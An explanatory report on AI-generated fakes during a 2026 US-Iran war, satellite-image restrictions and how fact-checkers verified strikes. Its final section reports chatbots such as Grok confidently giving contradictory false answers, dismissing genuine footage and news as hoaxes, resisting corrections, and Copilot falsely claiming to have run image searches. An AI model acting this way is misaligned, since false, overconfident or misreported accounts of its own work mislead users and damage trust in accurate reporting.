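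Payne (2026), in *FAKE Image Shows U.S. Embassy In Saudi Arabia On Fire*, easily identified the image as fake. Hive rated it 99.7% likely to be AI-generated, Gemini found a SynthID watermark, and the embassy in the picture was roughly rectangular, whereas satellite images show a larger, sprawling compound. Gemini's answer also included the false claim that there were no credible reports of a fire at the embassy. Payne knew about the drones and cited the ministry's statement and an AFP video showing little damage to the embassy.

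The ministry's description turned out to be badly misleading. Within days, anonymous sources told The Washington Post that a drone had hit the CIA's station inside the embassy and that part of the roof had collapsed, according to The New Arab's *CIA station in the Middle East struck by Iranian drone*. Reuters' *CIA Station in Saudi Struck by Iranian Drone* (2026) cites a separate source for the hit on the station. In April The Wall Street Journal reported that the second drone had flown through the hole made by the first and exploded inside, severely damaging three floors, and that the fire had lasted half a day, according to The Jerusalem Post. Several hundred people normally worked in the secure area during the day. *Scale of damage at US embassy in Riyadh after Shahed strikes revealed* (Yemets, 2026) attributes the account to current and former American officials.

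Payne's verdict on the image still holds, because the watermark and the wrong building show that it is fake however bad the fire was. But video from outside was poor evidence about damage inside, and the X user had good reason to distrust the words "minor damage". Showing that an image is fake does not prove the official version right, so a fact-checker who makes that claim too needs separate evidence for it.

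Adhikari (2026), in *US soldier crying on battlefield, Riyadh US embassy destroyed?*, examined another AI image of the wrecked embassy and a video of a crying soldier who says he can no longer see his daughter. One X user wrote above the video that American embassies "from Islamabad to Baghdad" had been set on fire and that Iran was attacking the US military base in Tehran, but the United States has no base there. Hive gave the video an overall AI score of only 33.1%, though it scored a small portion at 83.3%, and Adhikari saw the soldier's fingers merge with his phone.

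It may be the same clip that AFP described as showing a tearful American soldier inside a bombed-out embassy, in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), carried by The News International. Neither account names the embassy. It could be the one in Riyadh, but the close-up of a crying man shows no building that could confirm the location. The real drone strike made the scene plausible but is not evidence that it happened. The Washington Post's sources said the attack injured no CIA staff.

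A third kind of false material came from Riyadh itself. A video of a large fireball on a road spread as footage of the embassy attack, and The Times of India, The Economic Times and Russia's Sputnik were among the media that shared it, according to Alt News. Full Fact's *Video of blaze doesn’t show aftermath of drone attack on US embassy* found a copy posted on YouTube on 6 February, more than three weeks before the attack. Oneindia's *US Embassy in Riyadh Attacked?* traces it to a vehicle fire nearly 18 miles from the embassy, and EBU Spotlight calls it an unrelated car accident. Full Fact also noted that the road in the video has no visible greenery, while the embassy is off a tree-lined road.

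### Dubai airport

Early in the war an Iranian strike damaged a concourse at Dubai International Airport and injured four staff. The airport called the damage minor and said it had already cleared passengers from most of the terminals. CNN showed people running through a smoke-filled passage strewn with furniture.

On 3 March a ten-second video of a burning airliner and terminal began to circulate. Payne (2026) reports a score of 99.8% from the AI detector Hive in *Video Does NOT Show Burning Plane, Airport Terminal In Dubai*. The Hong Kong fact-checker Factcheck Lab (2026) noticed a fire engine spraying water into the air and a warped set of boarding stairs. It also compared the terminal with Google Maps and found that the real Dubai terminal has a different structure and no "DUB" sign on its roof.

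Thai PBS Verify's *Viral video claiming Iranian attack on Dubai Airport confirmed as AI-generated* examined what seems to be the same video on a Facebook page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The caption, in Somali, correctly said that an Iranian attack had disrupted the airport and temporarily stopped its services. Yet one of the article's headings states that "Dubai Airport was not targeted by an attack", although the article later describes explosions in Dubai and suspended flights. The Thai team correctly judged the video to be AI-generated, but that did not justify the heading's claim about the airport. Payne avoided this mistake by describing the real damage in the opening paragraph, next to the verdict on the video.

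Sharon (2026), in *Dubai airport under attack, distressed passenger cries for safety?*, identified a later video of a woman begging for help at the airport as AI-generated. Then, on 16 March, a drone hit a fuel tank near the airport, started a large fire and halted flights. BOOM found that an X user had illustrated the news with a video of a 2020 market fire in Ajman, another emirate. Anyone who remembered the debunked video of 3 March might have dismissed reports of the real fire as another fake.

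The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that debris from intercepted weapons started a fire at Jebel Ali, Dubai's port. But Atkinson traced a picture said to show Iranian damage there to a container ship explosion in July 2021.

### Keeping the event and the picture apart

A reader can check such a picture by writing down what supposedly happened, where and when, and then looking for evidence from other sources, such as reporters on the scene, official statements, and other photographs and videos. It helps to check the attack and the extent of the damage separately, because the evidence for them often differs. At Erbil, the attack was certain but it was unclear whether the base had been damaged. In Riyadh, officials admitted the attack but understated the damage. The date of a finding also matters, because an airport that was not on fire on 3 March may be on fire on 16 March.

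The next step is to look for the original. A reverse image search on the whole frame may fail if AI has replaced half of it with flames, so it helps to crop out the fire and search again with the skyline, the road or the buildings. If an older or plainer version turns up, fact-checkers can compare the fixed features and run both versions through a watermark detector. Without an original, they can compare the picture with maps and with genuine photographs of the aftermath.

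It then helps to report the two findings in separate sentences, with the event first. For Erbil, one could write, "Drones attacked the US base near Erbil airport on 1 March, and the extent of the damage is unclear. This picture is an AI-altered version of a photograph that shows a much smaller fire." When nobody can confirm whether the event happened, as was often the case inside Iran during the blackout, the first sentence needs to say so. A fake picture of an unconfirmed event is not evidence that the event didn't happen.

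In October, this procedure exposed a fake that detectors did not catch. On 8 October the Houthis, Yemen's Iran-aligned movement, attacked Riyadh's international airport and destroyed an airliner belonging to Saudia, the Saudi national carrier. An X account posted a video of a missile blowing the plane apart and claimed it showed the moment of the attack. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) ran the video through five detection services, including Hive and SynthID, and none returned a strong signal. News photographs confirmed the attack but exposed the video as fake, because the real wreck was at a different distance from the terminal and the roofline behind it had a different shape. Slow motion also showed a small service vehicle becoming as flat as cardboard when the blast threw it.

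The Lead Stories headline gives both findings, since it adds that real photographs show only the aftermath. Full Fact's *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) also found the video to be fake, but its verdict box reads "False. This video isn’t real and has been made with AI." Someone who read only the box would not learn that the airliner had really been destroyed.

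## Fake satellite images and the delay of real ones

Fact-checkers could compare the fake Riyadh video with news photographs of the wrecked airliner. Photographers rarely get into a US naval base or an Iranian missile site during a war, so for most military targets fact-checkers need satellite images instead. In the first days of the war, these were often available. On 2 March CNN published a satellite image of a still-smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). On 6 March the supply of new images began to shrink.

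### How two images show a strike

Investigators confirm a strike by comparing satellite images from before and after the reported attack. They first match roads, runways and coastline to a map, because the caption may name the wrong base. Then they need to know when the satellite took each image. Satellite image companies list the date and time in their catalogues, but a screenshot on X often shows neither.

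The closer together the before and after images are taken, the more precisely they date the damage. If they are a day apart, a new crater dates from that day, but if they are three weeks apart, it could come from any of several attacks. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, which is a large part of why journalists relied on it.

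A satellite image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In the sharpest commercial images it is about 30 centimetres, so a hangar measuring 30 metres by 60 fills some 20,000 pixels, and a hole in its roof is easy to see. Images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites are free, but their pixels are ten metres wide at best, so the same hangar fills only 18. An investigator might see that the roof has turned dark but couldn't tell what burned underneath.

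Shadows can help check the date of a satellite image. A structure of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e), where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. At noon in Bahrain, e is about 49° on 10 February and 56° on 1 March, so a 20-metre mast's shadow shortens from roughly 17 metres to 13 metres between those dates. Shadow length also depends on the hour, so this check works best when the time of the picture is known. The viewing angle also changes between satellite passes, which makes tall buildings appear to lean in different directions.

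Two genuine images of a busy base taken at different times will differ even in undamaged areas. Software can line up the ground in both, but cars will have moved and shadows will usually have changed. An "after" image that shows all the same cars in the same places, with the same shadows, as the "before" image is suspicious, even if the buildings match.

### The radar that was in the wrong country

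The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, posted a pair of images on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post had more than 950,000 views by the time DW's *Fact check* (2026) was published on 29 March. BBC Verify describes a fake from the same newspaper as showing extensive damage to the US Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Only the caption on the X post placed the radar in Qatar, and both outlets trace the fake to a February 2025 satellite image of the Bahrain base, so they are almost certainly describing the same picture.

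Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, found the "before" image on Google Maps, where it shows the naval base in Manama, the capital of Bahrain. Other users had been sharing the before-and-after pair as Al Udeid, the American air base outside Doha. A wrong caption alone would not have ruled out real damage in Bahrain.

DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. BBC Verify then found three vehicles in exactly the same spots in the "after" image, supposedly taken a year later. This is hard to explain unless someone made the second image from the first. One car might have a reserved space or not have moved for months, but this is much less likely for three vehicles beside a building that has supposedly just exploded.

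Google's detector also found a SynthID watermark in the "after" picture. The watermark alone could have meant that someone had sharpened a real image with AI, as with the photograph of the pilot in Kuwait, but other evidence ruled that out. Summers noticed buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" picture that were missing from the "before" picture, and DW found that structures changed shape between the two.

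Yet Iran had hit the base shown in the picture. BBC Verify confirmed several videos of drones and missiles striking the headquarters on the first day of the war. Genuine satellite images published by Reuters showed damage there, including to a white dome that also appears in the Tehran Times pair. A pair of images in the New York Times also showed damaged buildings, although the details differed from those in the fake. Al Jazeera reported on 1 March that two ballistic missiles had also struck Al Udeid, the base the caption referred to.

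BBC Verify dates the fake to the day after the first strikes on the base, five days before Planet delayed any images of the Gulf, so the delays cannot have prompted it. They did make later fakes harder to expose. For this one, Summers had genuine Reuters and New York Times images to compare it with by 3 March, before the delays began.

### Stolen logos and made-up coordinates

People who would question a dramatic video may trust a satellite image because so few organisations can take one. Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, told DW that the difficulty of capturing a satellite image doesn't make it any harder to fake. A faker can take a real picture from Google Earth and ask an AI tool to add smoke. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, said that most people have seen few satellite images, so they will probably miss a small change.

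One fake image showed an airfield with three jet shapes painted on the ground, one of them inside a crater, suggesting that the Americans had bombed a decoy. Md. Touhidul Islam, of the Bangladeshi fact-checking site Dismislab, found a post of it with more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, according to The EurAsian Times (2026), which carried AFP's reporting. AFP also found a SynthID watermark. Anyone can check printed coordinates in seconds by typing them into a map and seeing whether they lead to the place shown.

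An account on X impersonated MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images and published pictures of American military activity during the war. The impostor account, created in January, used the company's logo and gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland". One of its images showed Ras Laffan, Qatar's huge gas-processing site, in grainy black and white under many plumes of smoke.

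DW found the same storage tanks on Google Earth, so the base picture was probably real, but the smoke was fake. All the explosions were at nearly the same stage, whereas fires that start at different moments should have plumes of different sizes. MizarVision had already said in February that any X account using its name was an impostor, and it publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. Checking the company's own channels would have exposed the account without any analysis of the image.

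Real Iranian missiles had hit Qatar's gas facilities, which again made the fakes believable. Another picture of burning Qatari fields still had the Gemini logo in its corner. An AI detector gave it a score of only 73%, which would have been weak evidence that it was fake without the logo.

Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, told AFP that OSINT had offered a way around wartime censorship and that "disinformation agents" were now preying on it. Impostor accounts copy the arrows, labels, coordinates and sober tone of real OSINT work, but they cannot easily provide a catalogue number for the image or a version that others can download. Careful investigators usually say which company's satellite took a picture and when, which gives readers something to check.

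### How access to real images shrank

CJR gives the fullest account of the American restrictions. The EU made its delay over the Gulf of Oman public in July, but it never announced an earlier one over the eastern Mediterranean and Gaza. That one came to light in late October, when Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, writing for the investigative group Bellingcat, compared the times at which Sentinel images became available. The main changes were these:

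| Start in 2026 | Provider | Area | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet Labs | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | Four-day delay |
| 9–11 March | Planet Labs | All of Iran and nearby allied bases added | Two-week delay |
| 28 March | EU Sentinel satellites | Eastern Mediterranean, Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 24-hour delay |
| 4 April | Planet Labs | Iran and the wider conflict region | Indefinite hold, with case-by-case releases |
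| Early July | Planet Labs | Middle East | Some access restored |
| 15 July | EU Sentinel satellites | Gulf of Oman | 24-hour delay |

The April hold applied to images taken from 9 March onward, including those whose two-week delay had already run out. Planet said it would still release images for urgent needs or in the public interest, but that left the company to decide what qualified. Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*.

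Vantor, the other large American supplier, formerly called Maxar, is missing from the table because its main restriction predates the war. It had never released images of bases used by American or allied forces, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In March it also limited who could order new images or buy old ones of parts of the Middle East, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. Early in the war it gave the media some images, mostly of damage in Iran, but its one-off releases of Gulf images stopped within days.

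SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. Two days later the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. Access to images increased in autumn but did not return to normal. In early October Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from an image reseller, told customers that the no-go zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), published on 29 November, still described access as partly restored.

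On 26 May American officials asked the EU to hold back Sentinel images of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours, and the Council of the European Union recorded the request in a July decision. The EU declared the decision null and void two weeks after publishing it, but Williams found that the delay continued. An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the unannounced delay of images of Gaza was meant to reduce threats from the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours. On 5 November the EU confirmed that it had "restrictive measures" in place but did not say where, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

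A day's delay matters a good deal for tracking ships or checking a claim while people are still sharing it, but hardly at all for counting ruined buildings. During most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images appeared in less than three hours on average, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*.

### Orders, requests and reasons

The Decoder reported that in March Planet and Vantor told The Washington Post they were not acting on government orders. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government. Its explanation changed on 4 April, when it told customers that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". Vantor continued to deny any explicit request. It told CJR that, unlike some competitors, it had kept its policies consistent for many years.

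These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a company can withhold images at the government's request without being ordered to. American satellite companies need a government licence, which includes "shutter control", a power to order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used it. Since 2020 the rules have also required any restriction to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A company that agrees to a voluntary request is formally making its own choice, so the government does not have to show that an indefinite hold over several countries meets that requirement.

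The companies may still find it difficult to refuse the government's requests. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion piece, describes the requests as pressure. Ollie Ballinger, who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, points out that the government is these companies' biggest customer. The trade publication Breaking Defense (2026) likewise describes Planet and Vantor as beholden to the US intelligence agencies through their contracts.

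Planet said the government had asked every provider, but Vantor said it had received no explicit request. Officials may have seen no need to ask a company that already withheld pictures of the bases, or they may have made their wishes known less formally. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, declined to answer questions about the matter. The April email is good evidence of a request to Planet, but it is not evidence that the government was behind the company's first delay on 6 March.

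Both companies said they were protecting allied forces. Planet said it wanted to prevent "adversarial actors" from using its images to target allied troops and civilians. The danger is real in principle, because an attacker can use a recent image to see where aircraft are parked, whether a missile hit, and whether the target needs another one.

But CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources. It had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, according to a Financial Times investigation that CJR cites. On 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. MizarVision, whose name the impostor on X had used, was among the firms that CJR linked to the conflict. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered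 pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the argument for a delay but not for an indefinite hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," Lair told CJR, and guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. That guess is hard to test, but his objection about time is stronger, because parked aircraft and troops move and a picture several weeks old is a poor guide to where they are. The objection is weaker for a fixed radar, since Iran might still learn from an old image that an earlier strike had missed, though it could have learned the same from its own satellite pictures.

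The area covered by the restrictions is also hard to explain by the safety of American troops alone. It included parts of Gaza and Lebanon where no US forces were officially stationed, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). In November the House Intelligence Committee was asking for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could give officials more influence over what those companies publish.

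### Working without American images

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout removed independent checks during the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, noted that news organisations had used early images to investigate the Minab school strike. If that strike had happened in mid-April, they would have had to find another satellite or wait.

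Many investigators bought images from Airbus in France, often for a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. By May, European companies were gaining business from news organisations, insurers and energy traders, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026). Their pictures could be as sharp as American ones. Lair told Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, that the main problem was how often a satellite passed over the same place, since a single image, however sharp, cannot show which night a building burned.

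Free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites filled some of that gap. Sentinel-2 takes ordinary pictures by daylight, while Sentinel-1 sends out radar pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Intact buildings reflect radar differently from rubble, and a Bellingcat tool uses that difference to map probable damage across Iran and the Gulf by comparing echoes over time. The tool can locate a damaged district, but investigators still need a sharper image or video from the ground to see what stood there and what hit it.

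Video and satellite data worked well together when each made up for a weakness in the other. For a New Lines Magazine investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, Chris Osieck and colleagues geolocated videos from social media, then modelled the smoke and wind with data from weather and science satellites. The magazine bought Airbus images where it needed more detail. Someone could fake a video of a burning depot, but would struggle to make the smoke match independent satellite data and the wind that day.

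When The Washington Post tried to count the damage to US bases, the most detailed recent pictures came from Iran. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), the Post's reporters located 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. They also laid the Iranian pictures over the last sharp Planet images from before the cut-off.

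This check works even though Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show a hole in a roof. If an Iranian picture shows a burned warehouse, the matching pixels in the European image should have changed too, and someone who invented the fire could not have added it to the EU's archive. The check is much weaker for objects smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel, such as a single vehicle or a small antenna.

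The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures did not show. The 228 targets the newspaper reported on 6 May were 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. They included several radar systems that help warn of incoming attacks, and the damage was much greater than the US government had acknowledged. BBC Persian, The New York Times and the Daily Mail made their own estimates using similar methods.

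Two months earlier, an Iranian newspaper had posted a fake picture of a damaged American base. Rejecting every later Iranian image because of it would have removed most of the evidence for the count. The European and older American images made it possible to use the Iranian ones without relying only on Iran's account of its own success.

Iran had reason to publish its hits but not its misses, so the count does not show how accurate its missiles were. The count would also leave out damage under an intact roof and buildings that crews had repaired before a satellite passed. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that the team would normally have used current images from American companies. With Planet's newer images, they could have measured the damage more precisely and been fully confident that the images were real.

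## Why chatbots failed as fact-checkers

Anyone on X can ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to check a picture, and it answers in public beneath the post. Mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on the first day of the war, according to *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an analysis by Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ. On 5 March Musk encouraged users to "fact check and ask questions about any post" with Grok. Grok's answers were often wrong. It said fakes were real, and told people that genuine pictures of a bombed school and its victims' graves came from other countries and years.

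### The school and the graves in Minab

In about a day, Grok gave three different accounts of a video showing the aftermath of the Minab school strike. Chandra (2026) collected them for BOOM in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*. Grok told some users that the video showed the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When one asked for proof, Grok linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. When another user pointed out the difference, Grok replied that every detail matched and that there had been "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school".

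Other users were told that the video showed a 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul. Later replies correctly placed it in Minab and described the match as 100%. All three answers sounded equally certain, so a user who saw only one could not tell whether it was right. Better evidence already existed, because on 28 February the investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to a spot in Minab and posted the coordinates.

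The Kabul answer also damaged trust in the news organisations that had got the story right. EBU Spotlight reports that users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake image of the destroyed school. Grok repeated for hours that the image was from Kabul, called the media reports a hoax, and accepted unsupported claims from disinformation accounts. Journalists at the Spanish news agency EFE complained after Grok made the same claim about a video they had posted. Unlike the error, the correction did not go viral, and the complaint drew many insults, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026).

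A few days later, chatbots also misidentified an aerial photograph of graves being dug for the children. The Guardian reported that Gemini had described it as a burial of earthquake victims in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, in 2023. Grok described it as a burial of Covid-19 victims in Jakarta, Indonesia, in July 2021. In other replies, Grok gave a different explanation for the same images, according to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), a review by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran.

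Alt News (2026) showed that the photograph was authentic. A reverse image search led to a post by Iran's foreign minister, and Reuters had published the picture on 2 March with a caption naming Minab. Reuters credited Iranian sources, so the caption was weak evidence on its own. Alt News then used Google Maps to match another picture of the burial site, from the Iranian embassy in India, to the cemetery in Minab.

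By then, an Indian lawyer with a large following had told a politician who posted the photograph that it came from "Indonesia during Covid". That post had more than 600,000 views when Alt News wrote about it. It's unclear whether the lawyer got the claim from Grok, Grok got it from posts like his, or both got it from somewhere else.

Grok and one Gemini model also made the opposite mistake about the same tragedy, identifying a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, according to Full Fact. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert, judged the image to be AI-generated. The earliest copy Full Fact could find came from an account that had called it an AI-generated photo.

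### Missiles and fires in the wrong places

ASL19 describes a video of missiles raining on an Israeli city and making no sound when they hit. When asked about it in English, Grok said it was real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong, because the video was AI-generated. Grok also often said the ten-second Tel Aviv clip that Malashenko investigated was real.

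Chatbots also misidentified real footage. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a video showed fire running along the drainage channels beside a boulevard. Grok identified it as the 2017 Skirball wildfire in Los Angeles. Users posted footage of that wildfire for comparison and added Community Notes to Grok's reply, but Grok did not change its answer. Then Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Grok to revise its answer based on the note. Grok acknowledged the strikes on Tehran's oil depots but still said the video was not real, and dismissed the Persian road signs as edits.

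Grok also cited the lack of verified reports of burning oil in the sewers in that exact scene, but this was very weak evidence during Iran's blackout.

On 8 March a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in Scotland, and an X account posted a video of it, claiming that it showed firefighting in Tel Aviv. Grok agreed that the video showed Tel Aviv and added that the scene was consistent with reports of falling missile debris. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that when another user asked about a real photograph of the Glasgow fire, Grok repeatedly called it AI-generated. Grok also dismissed genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as deepfakes.

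Grok later changed its answer about the Glasgow video, saying it showed a fire in a Tel Aviv home in 2024. When Full Fact put the video to other chatbots, ChatGPT said it matched footage from 26 October 2024 of a fire in Tel Aviv, and a Gemini model also dated it to October 2024. These similar wrong dates may have come from the same misleading page, or Grok's public replies may have become a source for the others, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first.

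### What a chatbot does with a picture

A reverse image search turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint, then looks for matching fingerprints in a database. Chatbots usually use a less precise method. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes tests in which Columbia University researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists. Most of the chatbots described the picture in writing, searched the web for words from that description, and based their answers on the results.

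One description can fit many pictures. A model in the test attributed a photograph of a house damaged by an earthquake in Morocco to the war in Ukraine, apparently because pictures from both places showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. "Rows of new graves seen from above" would fit pictures from Minab, Jakarta and Kahramanmaraş equally well. Grok also placed a real video from Tehran in Italy because it "clearly shows Italian tricolor flags". Iran's flag has the same three colours, so a loose description could easily have led Grok to confuse the two.

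Only 14 of the 280 answers in the Columbia test gave the correct place, date and photographer. That score is a poor guide to how today's chatbots perform, because the models tested are now old and the newest of them, GPT-5, already seemed to run a real reverse image search some of the time. The test still shows how a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when it correctly identifies most of what is in the picture.

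Chatbots also have little information to find in the first hours after an attack. A model trained before 28 February could have learned a lot about the school attacks in Peshawar and Kabul but nothing about the one in Minab. If a search turns up few reliable reports, the chatbot may treat an older attack as the best match. Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher, told BOOM that reliable facts often don't exist yet in a fast-moving crisis, so chatbots cannot supply them.

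The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran offers some evidence that corrections help. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31% of Grok's answers about an AI-generated airport video called it real before a Community Note appeared on it, and that accuracy improved afterwards. But in the case of the Tehran fire, a correction didn't work even when a user pointed Grok directly to it.

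Posts on X can also make Grok's answers worse. Asked about its sources on Iran, Grok said that it prioritizes real-time X posts that come from verified accounts or have high engagement. If that is true, paid verification and popular lies could both influence its answers. But a chatbot's account of its own methods is weak evidence. In the Columbia test, Microsoft's Copilot falsely claimed to have run several image searches and checked copyright records. The Minab case is stronger evidence, because Grok repeated the Kabul claim while X users were spreading it to deny that the strike had happened.

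The wording of a question can also bias a chatbot's answer. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, told ASL19 that Grok's guess about what an image shows is based partly on the words in the question. This may explain why the same video got different answers in English and Arabic, although Grok could also have found different posts in each language. "Where in Tel Aviv is this?" is a particularly risky question because it assumes the scene is in Tel Aviv, which is what needs checking.

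Chatbots could admit more often that they don't know. OpenAI research cited by RTÉ found that training rewards language models for guessing rather than expressing uncertainty. When NPR (2025) asked several chatbots about pictures linked to the June 2025 war, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from that war but attributed it to the wrong military operation. Anthropic's Claude said that it could not authenticate the picture.

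### Why a watermark reader is different

A SynthID check is much more reliable than a chatbot because its result does not depend on news reports, posts on X or the wording of a question. But this is only possible because the check has a much narrower task, which is to detect a watermark. Google told Full Fact that a SynthID result cannot show how an image was altered with AI, or by how much. By this summer's football World Cup, images from OpenAI's tools could also carry the watermark, so a positive result no longer always meant that a Google tool had been used, according to Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*.

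Gemini gives watermark results and its own statements about events in the same chat window, so it is easy to miss the difference between them. For the fake picture of the Riyadh embassy, it gave a correct watermark result but also made a false claim about the real fire.

Google's image search has a similar problem. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) reports that a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found the tool had displayed inaccurate AI-written summaries of fake and misleading war images. Google had no immediate comment. A person who rightly chose image search over a chatbot could therefore still see the same kind of mistake at the top of the page. Opening the matching pages is safer than relying on the summary.

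### How often they were wrong

Full Fact ran the most relevant trial of 2026. From February, before publishing each fact-check, it asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) a neutral question about the claim. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok appears in 26 entries on the published list, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the trial, appears in nine. Full Fact did not say how many answers were correct, so these figures are not error rates.

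Several of the errors concerned the war. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet for footage of Israel's missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

Full Fact asked the chatbots again after publishing its fact-checks. Some answers improved, often because the chatbot had found the fact-check, but Grok still called the human chain real and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated.

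Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the trial did not reflect the normal ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. OpenAI's second objection is serious, because a chatbot that cannot open a link may never receive the image. Google's retest is less convincing, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the debunkings were already online. X did not respond to Full Fact or to RTÉ's questions about Grok's errors.

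Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026) measured Grok's error rate on a different subject, the 2026 World Cup. The Spanish fact-checkers and the University of Jaén asked Grok 766 questions about 46 viral items. On average, about four in ten answers were wrong, and Grok almost never cited a source. If Grok were wrong at that rate about both real and fake war videos, a video with a 50% chance of being real would still have only a 60% chance after Grok called it real.

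Chatbots seem to do better with written claims that have been around for a while. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, using 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In January, however, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The two tests used different questions, so they do not prove that chatbots improved. Neither measured whether a chatbot could recognise a fake image.

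### Safer questions to ask

A chatbot is most useful for finding details that a person can check. Mahadevan recommends asking it to describe only what is visible, list the buildings and vehicles, read any signs, and say which parts are too blurry to identify. He advises against asking "Is this real?" or whether a picture proves that one country attacked another, because those questions lead it to guess about things outside the frame.

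Investigators already use chatbots in this way. Foeke Postma of Bellingcat told CJR that chatbots sometimes picked out plants, building styles or small details he had not immediately recognised. Such clues are especially useful for a new video with no earlier copies. For the Minab video, a chatbot might have described the damaged building's shape and surroundings, and a person could then have looked for them on satellite images of the town.

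Chatbots can get even a simple description of an image wrong. One AI-generated image showed a missile with "In memory of Epstein Island victims" written on its side, but Grok told users it read "Death to Israel". It is safer to ask for an exact transcription, compare it with the picture, and translate it separately.

If a chatbot says a picture is old, the user can ask for a link to the older copy and compare the two. Grok linked to the NBC report on Peshawar, but opening the link did not lead to a matching picture.

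## Real footage dismissed as fake

Grok's wrong answers about Minab suited people who already doubted that anyone had bombed a school there, but many of them dismissed the evidence without asking a chatbot. In the first week of March, AI-generated pictures of the dead circulated alongside real ones, and someone who had just learned how common fakes were could easily reject a real picture.

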